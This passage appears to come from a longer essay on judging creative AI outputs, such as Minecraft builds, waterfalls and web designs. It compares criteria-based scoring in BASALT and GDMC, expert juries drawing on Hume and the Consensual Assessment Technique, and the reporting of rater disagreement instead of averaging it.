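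These sites have advantages over BASALT. A finished build takes seconds to look at, so the speed of comparing matters more than it does with five-minute videos. Hiding the models' names until after the vote prevents brand loyalty from affecting the result, at least when voters can't recognise a model from its builds. And because new models appear constantly, a ranking that can place a new one after a few dozen votes is more practical than a panel that has to meet again each time.

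However, the sites lack most of the controls that BASALT used. Voters are self-selected, nobody tests whether they know the game, and they don't have to explain their choices, so the sites can't use written reasons to filter out careless answers, as BASALT's organisers did in 2022. More votes will reduce random error but won't correct for bias in who chooses to vote. The task is also narrower, because a build on an empty plot has no village to match and no neighbours' farms to damage. A high ranking is therefore evidence that people like the look of a model's work, but it doesn't show whether the model could add a house to an existing village.

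## The case for scoring stated criteria separately

A vote for one build over another doesn't record the reason for it. Milani and colleagues reprint one rater's explanation of a choice between two houses in the 2022 BASALT contest. The rater judged the player on the right better overall because it managed to build a house, but said it used the wrong type of block. The ranking recorded only a win, so a team that saw only the ranking would have had no reason to change the blocks.

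A single verdict can also hide what raters agree about. Suppose two raters compare a spruce cabin with a sandstone villa, in a village of spruce cabins. Both think the cabin fits the village better and the villa looks better. One cares more about fit and the other about looks, so they vote for different houses. A researcher who asked only for the winner would see only disagreement. Separate questions about fit and looks would show that the raters agree on both and differ only over how much each should count.

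Raters may also overlook things. Michael Cook is a judge in GDMC (Generative Design in Minecraft), a yearly contest for programs that build whole settlements. In Salge, Aranha and colleagues' *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), Cook admits that he often forgets practical matters, such as whether there is enough light to keep monsters away. A list of criteria reminds every rater of the same things, although Cook had such a list and still forgot some of them.

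Organisers can judge separate criteria by comparison instead of giving marks out of ten. BASALT's raters compared two players on each criterion, whereas GDMC's judges give each program a score.

### The BASALT questionnaire

The 2022 raters answered factual questions about each player, then compared the two players on several points before choosing an overall winner. The table paraphrases the questions for the waterfall and the house.

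| Type of question | Waterfall | House |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, about each player | Did it create a waterfall? | Did it harm the village? |
| | Did the video end with it looking at a waterfall it had made? | |
| Comparative | Who moved more efficiently? | Who chose the better location? |
| | Who chose the better location? | Whose structure was most like a house? |
| | Who took the better picture? | Who was better at avoiding or removing unnecessary blocks? |
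| | Who seemed more human-like? | Who made better use of the blocks found in the village's other houses? |
| | | Whose house better matched the village's style? |
| | | Who built the better-looking house? |
| | | Who seemed more human-like? |
| Overall | Who was better overall? | Who was better overall? |

Two people who disagree about a factual question can usually settle it by watching the video again. Even the question about harm included examples of what counted as harm. The comparative questions depended more on taste, and raters could answer them with a draw or "not applicable".

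The house questions separate materials from style, which is useful because an agent can pick the right planks and still build a featureless cube. The waterfall task was to build a beautiful waterfall, but raters were not asked which waterfall was more beautiful. They could express a view on this only through their answers about the location, the picture or the overall winner.

Extra questions are cheap once someone has watched two videos. The 3,049 comparisons cost nearly $5 each and produced 27,905 separate answers, or about 53 cents per answer.

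Separate answers are most informative when an agent does well on one question and worse on others. GoUp's agent nearly matched the human players at making waterfalls but trailed them on every other waterfall question. Raters had to call location and picture a draw if neither player had made a waterfall, and a player who made one would presumably beat a player who made none. GoUp's reliability at making waterfalls therefore helped its scores on both questions, but it still fell short of the humans.

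The answers can also help a team find the fault in its agent. On the cave task, GoUp's agent struggled to find caves but was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have them. Milani and colleagues suggest that the part of the program that recognises caves limited its performance. If the team had known only that its agent lost overall, it would not have known where to look for the fault.

However, these breakdowns are based on far less data than the main ranking. Milani and colleagues calculated them from 394 comparisons among six competitors, or about 33 per competitor on each task. That is enough to show a large gap between GoUp and the humans, but not to distinguish between two agents of similar quality.

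### GDMC's scoring scheme

Each GDMC entrant writes a program that must build a settlement on a map it has never seen. In the early contests, the organisers ran every program on the same three maps, each about 256 by 256 blocks, and sent the results to a jury. Each judge explored all three of a program's settlements and gave the program four scores from 0 to 10. The next table condenses the questions that GDMC's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2020* lists to guide the scoring.

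| Category | What judges consider |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | Whether buildings suit the terrain and use local materials, and whether different maps lead to different settlements |
| Functionality | Whether a player can get around, find food and stay safe, and whether the place serves its villagers |
| Narrative | Whether the settlement suggests who lives there, what they do and how the place grew |
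| Aesthetics | Whether it looks good and consistent, with enough variation and no jarring features |

The category names can mislead. According to Salge and colleagues, aesthetics is less about beauty than about avoiding simple design errors that people notice at once but algorithms don't detect. A high aesthetics score may partly reflect the absence of these errors, such as leaves left floating where the program removed a tree.

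The organisers average the scores in each category over all the judges, then average the four categories to get the overall score. Eight judges returned scores in 2018, eleven in 2019 and eight in 2020. GDMC still used the same four categories in 2025, when members of the public judged alongside experts.

Judges need several maps to see whether a program adapts, but three maps show only part of what it can do. Tristan Smith, another judge, points out that this discourages entrants from giving a program a wide range of designs. If a program chooses at random between two centrepieces, such as a monorail and an open mine, there is a one in four chance that all three maps will have the same one and the judges will never see the other.

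On the organisers' scale, 0 means no discernible effort and 5 means a person can't tell whether a human or a program built the settlement. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) gives 6 to 9 as the range for an expert human and 10 as superhuman.

These descriptions give judges a common reference, but they divide the scale unevenly. The judge Quinn Kybartas finds it bizarre that the scale jumps from an inexperienced player at 5 to a team of experts at 6, because many settlements fall in between. Cook doesn't expect to need the upper half of the scale for a very long time and would like more room between 1 and 3. The published averages support this, as every category average for the six entries in GDMC's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2019* lies between 2.8 and 5.9.

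### What a list can leave out

The main objection to a list of criteria is that it may omit something important. GDMC's organisers expected this, and told judges that the guiding questions were only examples. In 2021 one judge, who had scored every entry by the guide, wrote on the contest's chat server that their favourite was not the one with the most points.

Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023), in *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, looked for the missing criteria in the comments 17 judges wrote about 21 entries between 2018 and 2020. The researchers labelled the ideas in the 2018 comments, then started from those labels when labelling the next two years. They discussed each year's labels until they agreed, and then grouped them into 15 themes, seven of which were sub-themes.

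Many of the themes match the official categories. Judges wrote about roads, food, local materials and protection from monsters, all of which appear in the guide. They also wrote about building interiors, which the guiding questions don't mention. They disliked rooms of the wrong size and unreachable floors, and seemed to judge interiors separately from the rest of the settlement.

Another theme was how the settlements affected the judges. Windmills and towers inspired wonder, and some judges explored when they were supposed to be scoring. One dug up mossy ruins to see whether anything was hidden underneath. None of the four categories covers whether a settlement makes someone want to explore it.

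Hervé and colleagues also count variety as a hidden criterion, but the 2020 guide includes variation between buildings under aesthetics. It seems fairer to say that judges gave variety more attention than its place in the guide would suggest.

The researchers conclude that suspension of disbelief unites the judges, meaning that a settlement has to meet a judge's expectations well enough to seem like a real place. A single wrong detail, such as a house hanging off a cliff on a giant foundation, can spoil this. An average of four scores reflects such flaws poorly, because a detail that ruins the whole impression may lower the score in one category by only a point or two.

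The study is a limited guide to what judges value. Comments were optional, so they show only what judges chose to mention. The scoring guide may have prompted some of the remarks about monsters. Judges also varied widely in what they wrote about, and sometimes praised and criticised the same feature.

The 2021 judge's remark also doesn't prove that the list was incomplete. Suppose a judge cares most about looks and gives a favourite entry 4, 4, 5 and 8, with the 8 for looks, for a total of 21. Another entry with 6, 6, 5 and 5 gets 22 and wins. The list is complete in this example, but the equal weights don't match the judge's priorities. People can also have a favourite that they don't think is the best.

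Organisers could test a list of criteria by also asking judges for an overall verdict. If two settlements get the same scores on every criterion but judges consistently prefer one of them, the list is incomplete. GDMC can't run this test on its official results, because it calculates the overall score from the four categories.

BASALT collected answers to specific questions as well as an overall verdict, and Milani and colleagues suggest using both to find out which factors influence the verdict most. But the organisers put the specific questions first and told raters that these might help them decide, so the verdicts may follow those answers more closely than they otherwise would. Organisers could test this by asking half the raters for the verdict first.

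Written comments can also catch what a list of criteria misses. Salge and colleagues report that several GDMC entrants cared little about their scores and much more about the judges' comments. Judges complained about missing bridges and poor lighting, and entrants sometimes fixed these problems the following year. This somewhat weakens the argument that separate scores explain a defeat, because a functionality score of 4.2 narrows down the problem but doesn't identify a missing bridge.

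### Whether raters agree more on specific questions

If people disagree mainly about how much each quality matters, they should agree more on specific questions than on an overall verdict. The BASALT papers don't show whether this is true, because they give no agreement figures for any question.

*World Craft* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does report agreement for each question. The system it describes turns a written description, such as a study that has sunk to the seabed, into a small playable scene viewed from above. Five experienced game players compared scenes that four versions of the system, using different AI models, made from 150 descriptions. For each pair of scenes, they answered three questions and had to choose one scene each time. The last column below converts kappa into the share of cases in which two raters would agree, assuming they chose left and right equally often.

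| Question, paraphrased | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose layout is more reasonable and more harmonious? | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Which has more valid details and fewer out-of-place objects? | 0.54 | 77% |
| Which reflects the description more accurately? | 0.65 | 82.5% |

Raters agree most on the question about the description, the only one that asks about a single thing. The other questions each combine two things. A scene can have a sensible layout but look ugly, or have many good details but several misplaced objects. Raters then have to decide which half of the question matters more, a choice that separate criteria are meant to remove.

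Raters agreed least about richness of detail, even though the versions differed more on it than on matching the description. The best version won 82% of its comparisons on richness and the worst won 19%, while the figures for matching the description were 69% and 38%. Larger gaps should make agreement easier, so the sizes of the gaps don't explain the difference in agreement.

This fits the idea that narrower questions help, but three questions are too few to establish it. Sun and colleagues also didn't ask these raters for an overall verdict, so we don't know whether they would have agreed on one less often.

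### One impression behind several scores

Separate scores are less useful if they all come from the same impression. A rater who is struck by one quality, or who likes the work as a whole, gives it better marks for everything else too, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the extreme case, four category scores contain no more information than one.

There are signs of this in GDMC. Jean-Baptiste Hervé, one of the organisers, found that aesthetics scores were related to overall scores, and suspects that some judges let a settlement's looks influence their marks for functionality. Kybartas roughly ranks the entries first and adds the scores as an afterthought, so those scores can't explain the ranking.

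The 2019 results are consistent with a halo effect. Across the six entries, the correlation between aesthetics and functionality was 0.83, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Correlations between all pairs of categories ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. But a skilled team with plenty of time may do better in every category, which would produce the same pattern.

Individual judges' scores could distinguish between the two explanations. If good programs are good at everything, one judge's aesthetics scores should predict another judge's functionality scores about as well as they predict the first judge's own. If there is a halo effect, they should predict the first judge's own scores better. Hervé and colleagues say the organisers publish the judges' scores, so researchers may be able to run this check without a new contest.

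A small experiment suggests that the halo effect has limits. *Word2Minecraft* (Huang, Nasir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns stories into Minecraft levels, tested with two older OpenAI models. Each of 17 participants watched one video of a level from each model. Thirteen preferred GPT-4o-Mini's level for its looks, but eleven preferred GPT-4-Turbo's for its functionality. So at least seven people chose different levels on the two questions, and a single impression can't have decided both of their answers.

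Huang and colleagues think that GPT-4o-Mini won on looks because it used more contrasting blocks. In a forest level, for example, it added lava, which made the map more colourful. Lava also sets buildings on fire in Minecraft, and the GDMC judge Jupiter Hadley complains that entrants never seem to consider this. Asking about looks and functionality separately can show that a feature helps one and harms the other.

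The experiment provides little evidence about which model was better, since it used only one level from each. If all 17 people had chosen by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would have come up about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time.

Organisers can reduce the halo effect by giving different criteria to different raters, so that no one scores both functionality and looks. They could also show functionality raters a plain map of paths, lights and food supplies, which would hide most of what makes a settlement attractive. Both methods need more people or more preparation. It is easier to have each rater score every entry on one criterion before starting the next, but the rater will still remember which settlements were beautiful.

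### Criteria that a program could count

Splitting a judgement into parts also makes it tempting to automate some of them. Hervé and Salge tried this with GDMC settlements, adapting measures developed for games such as Super Mario. They separately counted blocks that give light, help with defence, provide food or have a use, such as beds and chests, and divided each count by the number of blocks the program had added. They also counted how many of Minecraft's 252 block types a settlement used.

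They then compared these measures with the judges' average scores. Some measures were related to the scores, including counts of particular elements, the diversity of blocks, and whether the materials needed to craft the more complex blocks were present. Hervé and Salge call the work exploratory, which is fair because the contest had only 21 entries in its first three years. Testing eight such measures against five human scores also gives 40 correlations, and about two of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

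The counts also don't measure how a program uses the blocks. A room with fifty beds scores well on the functional measure, and a hundred torches in one square raise the light measure even if the rest of the town is dark. Hervé and Salge's "Aesthetic Metric" counts decorative blocks such as glass, coloured wool and hay bales, so a heap of wool can score as high as a stained-glass window.

Sun and colleagues report much stronger results for *World Craft*. Their eight automatic measures had correlations with the raters' choices of 0.86 or more, ignoring the sign. But each correlation is based on only four points, the averages for four versions of the system. With so few points, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and two of the eight don't. The measures may rank those versions well, but this is weak evidence that they could judge a single scene.

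*Word2Minecraft* shows how a plausible measure of visual interest can mislead. GPT-4-Turbo's levels used more types of tile on average than GPT-4o-Mini's (18 against 13), which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that they were more visually interesting. Most participants nevertheless preferred the look of GPT-4o-Mini's level. The averages came from 30 levels per model and the preferences from one level per model, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but variety clearly wasn't enough to make most people prefer GPT-4-Turbo's level.

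### Choosing the weights

Anyone who wants a single winner has to combine the criteria, and the choice of weights can decide who wins. The table gives the judges' average scores for GDMC 2019, with a simple average of the four categories in the last column. That average differs slightly from the published overall score for most entries but gives the same order.

| Entry | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Average |
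|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filip Skwarski | 5.82 | 5.18 | 4.91 | 5.73 | 5.41 |
| Julos14 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.91 | 5.34 |
| ArtCodeOutdoors | 5.09 | 4.45 | 4.73 | 5.73 | 5.00 |
| Berlier | 4.36 | 4.18 | 4.27 | 5.55 | 4.59 |
| ehauckdo | 3.09 | 4.27 | 3.73 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Adrian | 2.82 | 3.36 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.50 |

Skwarski beat Julos14 by three points out of a possible 440, with eleven judges scoring four categories. Cook would prefer a contest judged only on aesthetics, which Julos14 would have won. Kybartas puts functionality ahead of looks, which favours Skwarski. Julos14 would also have won without the adaptability category, by 5.30 to 5.27.

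Equal weights don't give the categories equal influence. The entries' averages were spread over 3.0 points for adaptability but only 1.3 for narrative, so adaptability did more to separate the entries, even though each category counted for a quarter of the score. BASALT's organisers faced the same problem when they combined their four tasks. GDMC could rescale the categories to the same spread, but that would magnify small and possibly accidental differences in narrative.

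Overlapping criteria cause a similar distortion. BASALT's questions about houses covered whether the blocks were right, whether the style matched the village and which house looked better. A rater who likes the choice of wood may reward it in all three answers, so averaging all the answers would count the wood three times. BASALT avoided this by ranking agents on the overall verdict alone.

An average also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A settlement with 9 for aesthetics and 1 for functionality gets the same average as one with 5 for both, even if nobody could live in the first. For some criteria, a minimum requirement makes more sense. The house task forbids harming the village, so organisers could disqualify any agent that wrecks a farm, however attractive its house. Minimum requirements work best for factual questions, because people can check the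 answer. A minimum score for beauty could disqualify an entry because one judge gave it a 4 instead of a 5.

Researchers could instead find the weights that best predict which attempt raters prefer overall. That would replace the organisers' opinion with evidence about what raters value. But it produces one set of weights for everyone. If half the raters care mostly about fit with the village and half mostly about looks, the estimate will give the two criteria about equal weight, even though neither group weighs them that way.

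## The case for qualified judges

Scoring each criterion separately doesn't settle whose scores should count. BASALT's quiz showed that raters knew Minecraft, but a person can know which monsters are dangerous and still be a poor judge of how a house looks. Supporters of expert juries would rather ask people whose experience makes them better judges than most, and use what those people agree on as the standard.

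### Hume's true judges

The classic defence of this view is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. It begins with two common beliefs that seem to conflict. Beauty is a feeling in the person looking, so nobody's feeling can be false, yet almost everyone thinks some tastes are better than others. A reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. Hume notices that people treat tastes as equal when two works are close in quality, but not when they are far apart. BASALT's raters likewise agreed most clearly about competitors that were far apart.

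Hume argues that feelings of beauty depend on real qualities in objects, and that some people are better at detecting those qualities. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

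Hume's true judge has good sense, a delicate perception of small qualities, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice. Hume takes the "joint verdict" of such judges as the standard of taste. Practice includes looking at the same work more than once, because the first look is hurried and showy work often pleases only at first. The GDMC judge Michael Cook spends a lot of time flying around the settlements, but found that walking gave him a much better sense of the space. Someone who votes on a Minecraft build within seconds would not meet Hume's requirement of practice.

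Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. The best works are those that true judges approve, and true judges seem to be those who approve the best works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* gives the usual reply, which is that the five marks identify the judges without reference to their verdicts. Hume says that whether someone is unprejudiced or has good sense is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. But this reply leads to a regress, because somebody still has to decide whether a judge's perception is delicate enough or whether they have made the right comparisons.

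Contest organisers could test part of a judge's qualifications directly by copying a Minecraft house, turning one stair block the wrong way in the copy, and asking candidates for the jury what has changed. Anyone who notices has something like the wine tasters' delicacy, and the organisers can confirm it without judging beauty themselves. The test would not show how much a misplaced stair should count against a house.

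Hume also accepts that good judges can differ without any of them being at fault. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Scholars disagree about whether Hume's true judges would ever differ in their final verdicts. If these judges are real people, with their own temperaments and native cultures, a jury of them can settle some disputes about waterfalls but not others.

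### Agreement among experts as a measurement

The psychologist Teresa Amabile turned a similar idea into a laboratory method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982). Researchers still use it to measure how creative a piece of work is.

The researcher first gives everyone the same open-ended task and materials, such as paper shapes for a collage. Judges with experience in the field then rate how creative the results are. They work alone, see the pieces in different random orders, and rate them relative to each other rather than to the best work in the field. The researcher doesn't train them or tell them what creativity means. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they are just rating neat work as creative. The researcher then calculates how far the judges agreed, and uses their average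 rating as the measure of creativity only if they agreed well.

Unlike GDMC's scoring guide, which lists what judges should look for, Amabile's method lets experts respond to qualities that the researcher never thought of. Its drawback is that a high score comes with no explanation.

Published studies usually report reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. These figures are for the average of a panel's ratings, so two individual experts may still disagree quite often.

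The method depends on experts judging differently from other people. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested this in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. Ten experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 short poems. The non-experts agreed with each other much less than the experts did, and the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22.

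Careless rating by the non-experts can't easily explain such a low figure. Even if each non-expert's ratings had a reliability of just 0.1, the average of all 106 would have a reliability of 0.92. As a group, the non-experts seem to have rewarded different qualities than the experts did. A researcher therefore can't replace ten poets with a hundred students and expect the same ranking, though this doesn't show that the experts were right.

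The gap between experts and non-experts depends on the kind of work being judged. When members of the same team repeated the comparison with short stories, the correlation was about 0.7. This may be because most people read stories and few read poems. If so, ordinary Minecraft players might come closer to experts when judging houses than students did when judging poetry.

Later critics have focused on how loosely researchers apply the method. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, describe wide variation in practice, including in whom researchers accept as an expert. Using agreement as the test also has a weakness, because judges who trained at the same school may agree because they learned the same fashions. A panel of close colleagues could therefore pass more easily than one with a wider range of knowledge.

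### Where design professionals agreed

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked freelance professionals to judge AI-made work in five fields: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. They planned for five evaluators in each field, and 28 people took part in all. The evaluators came from Contra, a network of freelancers where most of the research team work.

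Four AI models responded to each brief. The briefs covered three stages of a project: first ideas, a mock-up and final corrections. An evaluator compared all six pairs of results without knowing which models had made them, and explained what had influenced the choices. The evaluator then rated each result from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the brief, how usable it was and how good it looked.

Hopkins and colleagues expected professionals to agree most about following the brief and least about looks. They report that this happened, but their tables give agreement coefficients for each model and stage, not for each question, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. In one disagreement about looks, an evaluator compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography and called it stylish, while another thought it looked heavy and cheap. Their group's scores for its visual appeal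 ranged from 1 to 4.

Agreement also changed from stage to stage. The study measures it with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the results in the same order. Five people ranking at random would average a W of 0.2, so the table also gives the average correlation between two evaluators' rankings, (5W − 1) / 4, which is 0 at chance.

| Stage | Advertising images, W | Average correlation | Landing pages, W | Average correlation |
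|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ideas | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mock-up | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Final corrections | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

For advertising images, evaluators agreed more as the work neared completion. Typography made up only 3% of their comments at first but about 34% at the last stage, and professionals can usually agree on whether text is readable. For landing pages, agreement fell. Some models produced much worse pages than others early on, but by the last stage all four produced acceptable ones, and evaluators increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

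Hopkins and colleagues conclude that experts share standards for competence but differ in taste once work is competent. This is plausible, but experts with identical taste would also disagree if the competent pages were nearly equal in quality, because small lapses of attention would decide the order. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed the same people to judge the same pages twice.

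The study also gives 60 values of Krippendorff's alpha, one for each model at each stage in each field. Half are below about 0.15, and twelve are negative. These low values may not reflect badly on expert judgement, because each covers only around six results from a single model, and those results may have been too alike in quality to give a high alpha.

The ratings and comparisons are not independent evidence, either. Before evaluators gave any ratings, the software showed them the ranking produced by their own comparisons. Someone who had just seen an image in first place might hesitate to give it a 2 for usability. This may partly explain why the correlation between usability and visual appeal was 0.82 at the last stage.

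When experts disagree, the winner can also depend on how the researchers count. In the first stage of brand design, Google's Gemini 3 image model seems to have been the evaluators' top choice most often, in 38% of rounds against 33% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. But GPT Image won 63% of its paired comparisons and Gemini only 49%. Evidently some evaluators loved Gemini's work while others ranked it near the bottom. A client who can pick the one designer who loves Gemini's work might prefer that model, while someone who has to please a committee would be safer with GPT Image.

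### Asking for a professional verdict

Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, tried to reduce the influence of personal taste by asking people which design they would be more likely to deliver to a client, rather than which they liked more. They invited 194 professionals to compare pairs of websites and web apps that ten AI tools had made from 30 briefs. Participants had to view both pages in full and choose one, without knowing which tools had made them. About a third did not describe themselves as designers, and many were web developers or researchers.

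The leading tool, Orchids, won 67.5% of its comparisons, ten points more than Figma Make in second place. Replit came last with 38.9%. Each tool took part in about 815 comparisons, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Several tools in the middle were too close to rank. Figma Make received summaries instead of the full briefs because it accepted only 500 characters.

We can infer little from these win rates about how far the professionals agreed. If Orchids had a 67.5% chance of winning each comparison, two people judging the same pair would agree only 56% of the time. If Orchids was plainly better on about two-thirds of the briefs and plainly worse on the rest, they could agree every time. Jung and colleagues report no agreement figure that would settle this. They do cite reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.97 from earlier work on adaptive comparative judgement, but Bramley and Wheadon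 showed in simulations that adaptive pairing can inflate such figures.

Asking whether work is fit to deliver probably makes people think about broken buttons and unreadable text as well as colours they like. But what a professional considers fit to deliver may differ from what the client would enjoy. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that expert taste matches that of ordinary users only moderately, and architects and laypeople often prefer different buildings.

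### GDMC's jury and the players

GDMC shows how much the kind of expert matters. *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) lists the 17 people who received the first year's settlements to score. Fourteen were academics, most of whom worked on games or AI, and one of the 14 was also an architect. The other three were an urbanist, a commercial game designer and a maker of Minecraft add-ons. Eight of the 17 returned their scores in time.

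Those eight judges agreed fairly well. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.51, which would give the average of all eight a reliability of about 0.89. Seven put the same program first. If they had chosen among the four entries at random, that much agreement would occur about once in 650 contests. The choice was easy, though, since the winner scored 4.38 overall and the runner-up 3.08.

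Hervé and colleagues report that some entrants complained that certain judges evidently didn't play Minecraft. The complaint had some basis. In the impressions that Salge and colleagues collected, Cook says he doesn't play regularly, and another judge, Mark Johnson, says he has little to do with the game outside the contest.

This matters most for functionality. One of the fastest ways to travel in Minecraft is to row a boat across ice. The organiser Jean-Baptiste Hervé wonders whether judges should reward a settlement with ice roads or mark it down as unbelievable. A player might see an excellent transport system where a city planner sees a hazard. Both perceive the settlement correctly but judge it for different purposes.

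Hume thinks a work is better or worse according to how well it serves its purpose, and that a critic should take up the position of its intended audience. If the settlement is for players, a judge who doesn't play has to learn what they need. Hervé suggests helping judges with a display that shows where monsters can appear, so that they don't have to remember the rules about light. Even experienced players might need it, because the judges in the first contest explored in a mode where monsters couldn't hurt them.

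Programming expertise can distort a verdict too. Quinn Kybartas, who researches generated stories, can usually guess which algorithms built a settlement, and is always impressed when a program connects every building across rough ground without altering the terrain. An ordinary player may not realise this is difficult. Rewarding such a feat makes sense in a research contest, but a player choosing a town to live in has no reason to care how hard it was to generate.

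The organisers have gradually widened the panel. By 2020, volunteers were judging alongside the invited experts, and the GDMC call for 2025 mentions both expert and public judges. When people first suggested a public vote, the organisers thought it would be statistically sounder but feared that entrants would get less useful feedback. A mixed panel keeps the experts' comments and adds people who may know the game better than the experts do.

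It also makes scores harder to compare between years. GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition* (2024) gives the winner's average as 4.38 in 2018 and 6.10 in 2024. On the organisers' scale, that is a rise from below the level of an inexperienced human to the bottom of the expert range. The programs have probably improved, as the 2024 winner simulated villagers who gathered materials and put up buildings one at a time. But volunteers may also be more generous than professors, and the results table gives only one average for the whole panel. The organisers could test this by mixing a few settlements from 2018 into a new round without telling the judges which ones they are.

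### The person who wanted the work

Most design work outside contests is done for a client, and some recent evaluations of AI agents judge work from the client's point of view. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators compare an agent's work with a human professional's work for the same brief and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

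Judging work by what a "reasonable client" would accept gives evaluators a fixed standard, which a ranking of AI tools lacks. But while nearly all the work fails, evaluators would mostly agree even by chance. It will become clear whether they share an idea of what is reasonable only as agents improve and more of their work is borderline.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, measures agreement on less lopsided judgements. Experts from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if chance agreement was around 50%. Many of these tasks produce work, such as legal documents and spreadsheets, with far more checkable content than a waterfall has, so the 71% figure is a reason to doubt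 that a small expert jury can settle questions of beauty.

In both studies, people other than the client judge the work. That makes the test repeatable, but it leaves out things that only the client knows. Suppose a player asks an agent for a house on a certain hill because the player's first shelter stood there. An architect may rightly say that the house would look better by the river, and an experienced player may rightly warn that the hill is dangerous at night. The player who asked for the house can accept both points and still want it on the hill.

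## The case for reporting disagreement instead of averaging it

An architect, an experienced player and the player who asked for a house can know the same facts about it and still judge it differently. Averaging their scores makes sense if each score is a rough estimate of how good the house really is. Critics of averaging doubt that taste works this way. If two people look carefully at two waterfalls and prefer different ones, perhaps neither is mistaken. In that case, averaging their scores hides a real difference in how they see the waterfalls.

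### Disagreement without a mistake

Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defines it as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither is at fault. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the artists' work well and have thought about it, and neither would improve her view by changing it. If they disagreed instead about how many chairs were in a room, at least one of them would be wrong.

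Kölbel doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless. Someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like may misjudge how pretty she was. Similarly, a BASALT rater who mistakes a natural waterfall for the agent's work has made an error that watching the video again would correct.

A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement, in which neither person is mistaken, is impossible. Suppose two people disagree about whether waterfall A is more beautiful than waterfall B. If it is, the person who denies it is mistaken, and if it isn't, the other person is.

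Realists accept this conclusion and say that one of the two is wrong even if nobody can ever find out which. Others reply that the two people don't disagree, because each is only reporting a preference. Kölbel objects that people distinguish "Matisse is better" from "I prefer Matisse". After studying the paintings again, someone may decide that it was never true that Matisse is better, though they did prefer Matisse at the time.

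His own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective, so that a belief is mistaken only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then contradict each other without either being mistaken. The number of chairs can't vary between perspectives, so if two people disagree about it, at least one is wrong.

Evaluators don't have to settle this debate, but it affects what an average can mean. If Kölbel is right, or if raters only report preferences, there may be no single fact about beauty for the average to estimate. If the realists are right, the average may be closer to the truth than most individual ratings, provided the raters' mistakes cancel out. But even a realist has a reason to publish how the raters split, since nobody can tell which of them were mistaken.

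### Disagreement as data

AI researchers came to a similar view for practical reasons. To train a program to classify text or images, they pay people called annotators to label examples, and usually keep only the majority's label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that this discards information. They asked online workers what relation each medical sentence expressed between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Their disagreement showed that the second sentence was vague.

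Aroyo and Welty also found that stricter instructions reduced disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to give answers they didn't believe. BASALT's organisers could have raised agreement the same way, by telling raters that taller waterfalls are more beautiful.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the subject its current name. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. The term covers only plausible differences, not errors caused by lapses of attention or the like. Plank asks researchers to release each annotator's labels and to test models against the full spread of answers instead of only the majority answer.

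Later work applies this to preferences between AI outputs. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two collections of such preferences, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review research from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the field for still treating disagreement as technical noise. Some datasets can't reveal disagreement. *TASTE* (2026) notes that only one person judged each pair of images in the training data for HPSv2 and HPSv3, two models that predict which generated images people prefer.

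### What one score hides

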